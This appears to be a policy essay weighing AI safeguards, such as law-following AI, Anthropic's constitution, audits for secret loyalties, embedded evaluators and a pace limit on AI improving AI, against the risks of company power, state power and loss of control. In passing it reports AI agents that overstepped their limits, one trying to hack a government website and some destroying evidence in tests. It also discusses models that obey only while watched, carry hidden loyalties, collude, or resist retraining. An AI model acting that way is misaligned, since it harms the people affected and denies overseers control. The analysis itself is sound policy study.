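Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both long-standing opponents of corporate power, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, a libertarian magazine, November 2026), would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its target comes from the literature on loss of control. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. The bill's remedy draws more on the critics of corporate power, since a public department would make decisions that the September accord left to company boards.

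A ban that applied to everyone would avoid one of Sacks's objections, because it would not leave Anthropic with a market of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to avoid, because the president would choose the head of the new department, who could decide which systems had a forbidden trait. Officials could use that power against a company that had annoyed them, as Judge Lin found they had done to Anthropic.

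On 12 November a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, an ordinary tool for holding companies to account, and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger. If those leaders warned the public to gain power, the warnings may now reduce that power. In court, they could either say they exaggerated or stand by their warnings and explain why they should be allowed to continue.

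## Which safeguards reduce one danger and raise the other

If the San Francisco lawsuit succeeded, it would weaken five AI companies and make loss of control less likely, without putting a new official in charge of AI. Most safeguards involve a trade-off, because a measure that restrains companies may strengthen a president, while competition, which also restrains them, may leave them less time to be careful. The table gives the likely effects of the main proposals, assuming somebody enforces them.

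| Safeguard | Company power | State power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep several companies level | Falls | Rises, because the state can replace any one of them | More likely |
| Break companies up | Falls | Rises | More likely if it adds developers at the frontier |
| Nationalise developers or merge them into one project | Falls | Rises sharply | Less likely if the project can afford to go slowly |
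| Release model weights | Falls, except for owners of chips | Could go either way | More likely |
| AI that obeys the law before its owner | Falls | Falls while the law restrains rulers | Less likely if the training works |
| A company constitution against power grabs | Falls if the company keeps to it | Falls if the state uses the standard model | Unclear |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Falls | Falls if the auditors are independent | Less likely |
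| Sell any model used internally | Falls | Little change | Could go either way |
| Buy from several suppliers | Falls | Little change | Less likely if the models differ |
| Equal AI for courts and legislatures | Little change | Falls for the executive | Little change |
| Let government block training | Falls | Rises | Less likely |
| Make companies wait before AI improves AI | Falls | Rises a little | Less likely |

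Almost all of these measures would weaken AI companies, so the hard choices are mostly about state power and loss of control.

### Competition against caution

A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend five months checking a new model and still release it first, but with a one-month lead, the same checks would put it four months behind. Cotra considers the idea of keeping several AI companies equally capable so that none can overpower a government, but she points out that a tighter race leaves less room for work on alignment. She also doubts that anyone could engineer such an exact tie.

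Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much caution to take, but caution slows it down. The fastest team builds the AI, and the less caution it took, the more likely a disaster is. Adding teams can raise the danger. Less obviously, so can telling the teams how capable they all are, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions. The model leaves out regulators and the customers who may abandon a careless company.

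Competition also strengthens the state, as the Pentagon showed when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

A single national AI project would have no domestic rival to beat, so it could take more time, but it would still have China to race against. The usual precedent is the American nuclear programme, which continued after its first rival fell behind. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on. Congress later put the programme under a civilian commission. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and that October the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

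Researchers at Forethought, including Davidson and Hadshar, leaned against a merger of this kind in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. ("AGI" means AI about as capable as people.) They thought it could reduce racing, but could also increase it if China responded by speeding up.

Nationalising only the leading company would leave some competition, but the president would then control the company's models as well as the army. American courts might stop a president who tried this without Congress. Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back less than two months later. If Congress authorised a takeover, it could attach conditions, such as requiring approval from outside the executive branch before anyone retrained the army's models,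 but these would be hard to enforce in a secret programme. Nationalisation therefore makes most sense if a company is about to become more dangerous than the president, and even then it would be hard to undo.

The effect of breaking up a company depends on how the government divides it. Splitting OpenAI into two companies with the same models and half the staff each would create an exact tie at the frontier. Separating Google's data centres from its AI developers would reduce Google's power without adding a competitor to the race. The independent developers might still race, but no harder than before. This kind of separation therefore looks better on both counts, although the record of American antitrust cases gives little reason to expect one soon.

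Releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the most thorough way to end a developer's exclusive access, and nobody can reverse it. The Commerce Department could not have withdrawn Mythos 5 in June if thousands of people had already downloaded it. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing orders, which undermines the safeguards that rely on refusal. That makes open weights useful to rulers as well as citizens. An American company can cut off a dictator who depends on its model, but not one who runs a model on his own computers.

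### AI that obeys the law before its owner

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a way to replace the check provided by soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should be loyal to their owners only within the law. These agents would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who told them to. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and expect a government staffed by such agents to be much more prone to tyranny.

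Older proposals required programmers to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and court decisions, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents. Making owners liable for what their agents do would also help, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that it is a weak safeguard in government, where the law often gives officials immunity.

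An agent that took the law against hacking seriously could reduce both dangers. It would not have tried to break into the Department of Education's website in search of a better answer, and it would also refuse to help a chief executive do the same thing on purpose.

One objection to law-following AI is that rulers can write the laws. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. A law-following AI in a German ministry would have had to decide whether the act was valid. The act had the required two-thirds majority, but the police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers had surrounded the building where parliament met. If the AI had accepted the act, it would have served the dictatorship from then on, but if it had rejected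 the act, it would have been overruling a parliament on its own judgement, which should worry anyone who fears losing control of AI.

Even honest courts can leave an AI agent unsure what the law is. After the two rulings on Anthropic's blacklisting, for example, an AI at the Pentagon would have struggled to decide whether Hegseth had acted lawfully. For most government work, an agent could refuse clearly criminal orders and refer doubtful cases to people. A ruler could still get around this by changing the law first, but he would have to do so in public, which takes longer and gives opponents some warning.

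*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds legal precedents for bodies that have duties without being full legal persons, such as Spain's entities without legal personality. Making the training last is a harder, technical problem, because an agent might obey the law during testing and stop when nobody is watching.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore propose that governments verify that agents obey the law before giving them official power. Test results so far are not reassuring, since some agents destroyed evidence of violence when a fictional chief executive told them to, although others refused. The legislature would have to make verification a condition of funding, because a president who wanted agents that would break the law for him would not write the requirement into his own contracts.

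### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes the character and priorities the company tries to train into them. The constitution calls for more than obedience to the law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes its passage on power, in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and says Claude should likewise refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

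To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that person, and whether the plan depends on secrecy. The constitution also covers cases where existing laws fail to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, or change to permit one. Claude may then consider what checks and balances are for. That partly answers the objection from 1933, but it gives more discretion to an unelected model.

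The constitution gives a higher priority to human oversight. If someone at Anthropic tried to misuse Claude, Claude could refuse to help, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist being shut down or retrained. An executive whose order Claude refused could therefore try to retrain it to comply. Anthropic could prevent this by letting Claude resist retraining whenever it considered an order illegitimate. But a model with mistaken or hostile goals could then resist correction too, which is what people who fear loss of control are trying to prevent. Anthropic has chosen not to allow such resistance, so the protection against misuse ultimately depends on people inside the company.

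Only Anthropic enforces the constitution. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that it does not specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, since the document needs to improve. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how many people would have to agree to remove the passage on power. The constitution also covers only general-access models. Anthropic has trained some specialised models that do not fully fit it, and a government customer might care most about those.

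Soldiers may have to answer to a court whether they refuse an unlawful order or obey one. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion without a licence that anyone could revoke or liability for a bad decision. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls Claude's constitution an alignment tool rather than a source of legal liability. A writer in Lawfare questions what gives Anthropic the authority to issue a constitution. The document certainly has less legal force than its name suggests. A law could require companies to publish such documents and report changes to them, which would at least make an unreported change a violation.

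Nobody knows whether the training would hold in a real power grab, and PowerBench tested only milder requests.

### Checking whom a model serves

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. Such audits might also expose goals that nobody intended. Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective suggests audits can work if auditors can see a model's training data and internal workings. Auditors also need to know that the model they examined is the one the customer installed, which they could check by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Each retraining would require another check.

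In 2026 outsiders began to get some of this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

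This improves on the narrow review of the Hugging Face breach. People inside OpenAI could also have answered in an afternoon many of the questions about government websites that Transluce had to investigate from outside. But the company decides what falls within the agreed range, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a model's hacking skills would help criminals and, if Armstrong and his co-authors are right, detailed news of a company's progress could make its rivals more reckless. One remedy would be to let assessors send the unredacted report to a regulator, or to a court if the regulator might be part of the problem.

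Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners, unlike METR's staff, have a regulator behind them that can order changes. Even with that power, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in March 2023. METR can publish a warning, but it can't make Anthropic act on one, and the arrangement is voluntary. The White House accord of September relies on company boards in much the same way.

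An assessor worried about a coup would also have to check who can change a model's training without anyone else's approval, who may use the strongest model without leaving a record, and whether an engineer who objects can reach someone outside the company. Answering these questions takes less technical skill than searching a model for hidden goals, and the answers would be useful even if that search failed.

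### Sharing the strongest models

Cotra proposes that companies let anyone buy the models they use internally. A company could then no longer keep a far stronger model to itself and use it to design weapons or build an even better model. She also proposes that companies train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that would stop a chief executive from secretly retraining them. Both proposals need a third party to check compliance.

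In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations. The sales rule would have forced it either to sell Mythos to everyone, including hackers, or to stop using it. Stopping would have reduced both dangers, whereas an open sale would have reduced Anthropic's advantage by spreading a dangerous capability. The law could allow sales only to vetted buyers, but whoever vetted them would gain power over everyone else. It would also need to cover prices and quantities, or a company could comply by offering its best model for a billion dollars a day. No country has tried such a rule for AI. The closest precedent in American history may be the ban on secret railway discounts, which was slow to take effect.

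Governments could more easily start by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Suppose each supplier's model independently has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty. If an army buys from one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all its systems are disloyal. If it buys a third of its systems from each of three suppliers, the chance that all are disloyal falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least a third are disloyal rises to 14%. Davidson thinks plotters might need only a tenth of an army's systems to stage a coup, so one disloyal supplier could be enough.

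The army would get much more protection if no weapon fired without approval from two suppliers' models, because the chance that two or more of the three are disloyal is only about 0.7%. However, that figure assumes the suppliers are independent, and they may not be. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and Cotra warns that misaligned systems in rival armies might even cooperate against both governments. Double approval would also slow the army down, and generals would want to switch it off in a war.

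Having several AI suppliers does little to restrain a president who can give all of them the same orders. Giving courts and legislatures the same access to AI as the executive would restrain the president more directly. If the executive can draft 10,000 regulations in a week, a court with a few clerks can't review them, but one with equally good AI might. Legislators could use AI to search contracts and spending records for signs that someone was changing whom the government's systems obey. The executive would still control the army and police, so this safeguard would work only if officials still obeyed court rulings and legislative votes.

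In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for a dollar, but the agreement ran through the General Services Administration, an executive agency. Courts and legislatures that want to check the president should buy their AI themselves, preferably from suppliers the executive does not use. The legislature can arrange much of this by funding it. Nobody has yet measured whether AI helps courts and legislatures restrain an executive. They would also have to avoid depending on their own supplier, which might have cases before the court or an interest in bills before the legislature.

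### Amodei's plan

Someone has to be able to stop a dangerous model, and in the United States that is increasingly the federal government. After Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government had the power and the will to stop a frontier model but no clear answer about who should decide, or on what evidence.

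According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed an evaluator without the power to block a model's release, and eight days later Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse one. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

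Amodei asked for more on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- companies assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders test and audit them;
- evaluators work inside the companies;
- a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself with little human involvement;
- government paces progress at the frontier.

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

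Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that the plan covers models from the start of training or internal use. The government could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency would set capability levels that a company could not exceed without matching safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train.

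This would make it much harder for a company to build a decisive lead in secret. It would also give officials a powerful way to punish any company they disliked. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. That would be better than the June order or the unpublished release framework, but it would protect companies much less if the president could dismiss the agency's heads at will. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons and get a judge's approval for any long delay.

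In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could set stricter safety rules, and wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This would spread some of the power more widely, because a state legislature or a jury could still act if federal officials excused a friendly company.

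The list of dangers that would trigger intervention is a weaker point. Anthropic's June framework listed biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development, but not the use of AI to seize power. A confidential draft from October would have allowed the government to block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A bloodless coup might not meet those thresholds. Regulators could easily add secret loyalties to the list, but they would be poorly placed to block a model for its loyalty to the president who appointed them.

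The speed limit is more promising, because it could reduce both dangers. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If this slowed progress so that capability doubled every three months instead of every month, a company three months ahead would lead by a factor of 2 rather than 8. Evaluators would also have longer to find problems. But the limit would have to apply to everyone, because if the law exempted a government laboratory, the executive branch would pull ahead while the companies waited.

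Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total less than three months, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and it has some value as a demonstration that a wait is possible.

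In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had criticized Amodei's earlier essay, arguing that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning. The November plan partly meets this objection by calling for a law. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published a rival essay that, according to Parekh, named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

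The prospects for a law are uncertain. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want to act on AI. But Trump could veto any bill they pass, including the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence outright.

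### The call by 21 countries

Governments outside the United States have reason to want a say, since an American agency would answer to American voters at best. On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website. They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

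*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Almost every frontier AI company is based in one of those six countries, so the signatories can't inspect most frontier laboratories. They can influence what companies sell, because few developers would want to lose the European market. But a rule about deployment would not cover a model that a company kept for internal use, which is the case that worries Cotra. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published in November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

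An international institution could make power harder to concentrate if several rival governments had to agree before it cleared a dangerous model. But those governments might disagree for months while a company or a non-member country went ahead. And if the institution controlled the strongest AI rather than just inspecting it, it would become the most valuable target for a coup.

The September statement is mainly about loss of control. Its signatories insist that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they do not specify which humans. The signatories include representatives of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, where voters cannot remove the ruler. A dictator whose drones obeyed him perfectly could pass a test for human control. The statement also requires AI to comply with international law, which forbids much of what he might do with the drones. But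 it proposes no test of whether anyone else in the country could stop him.
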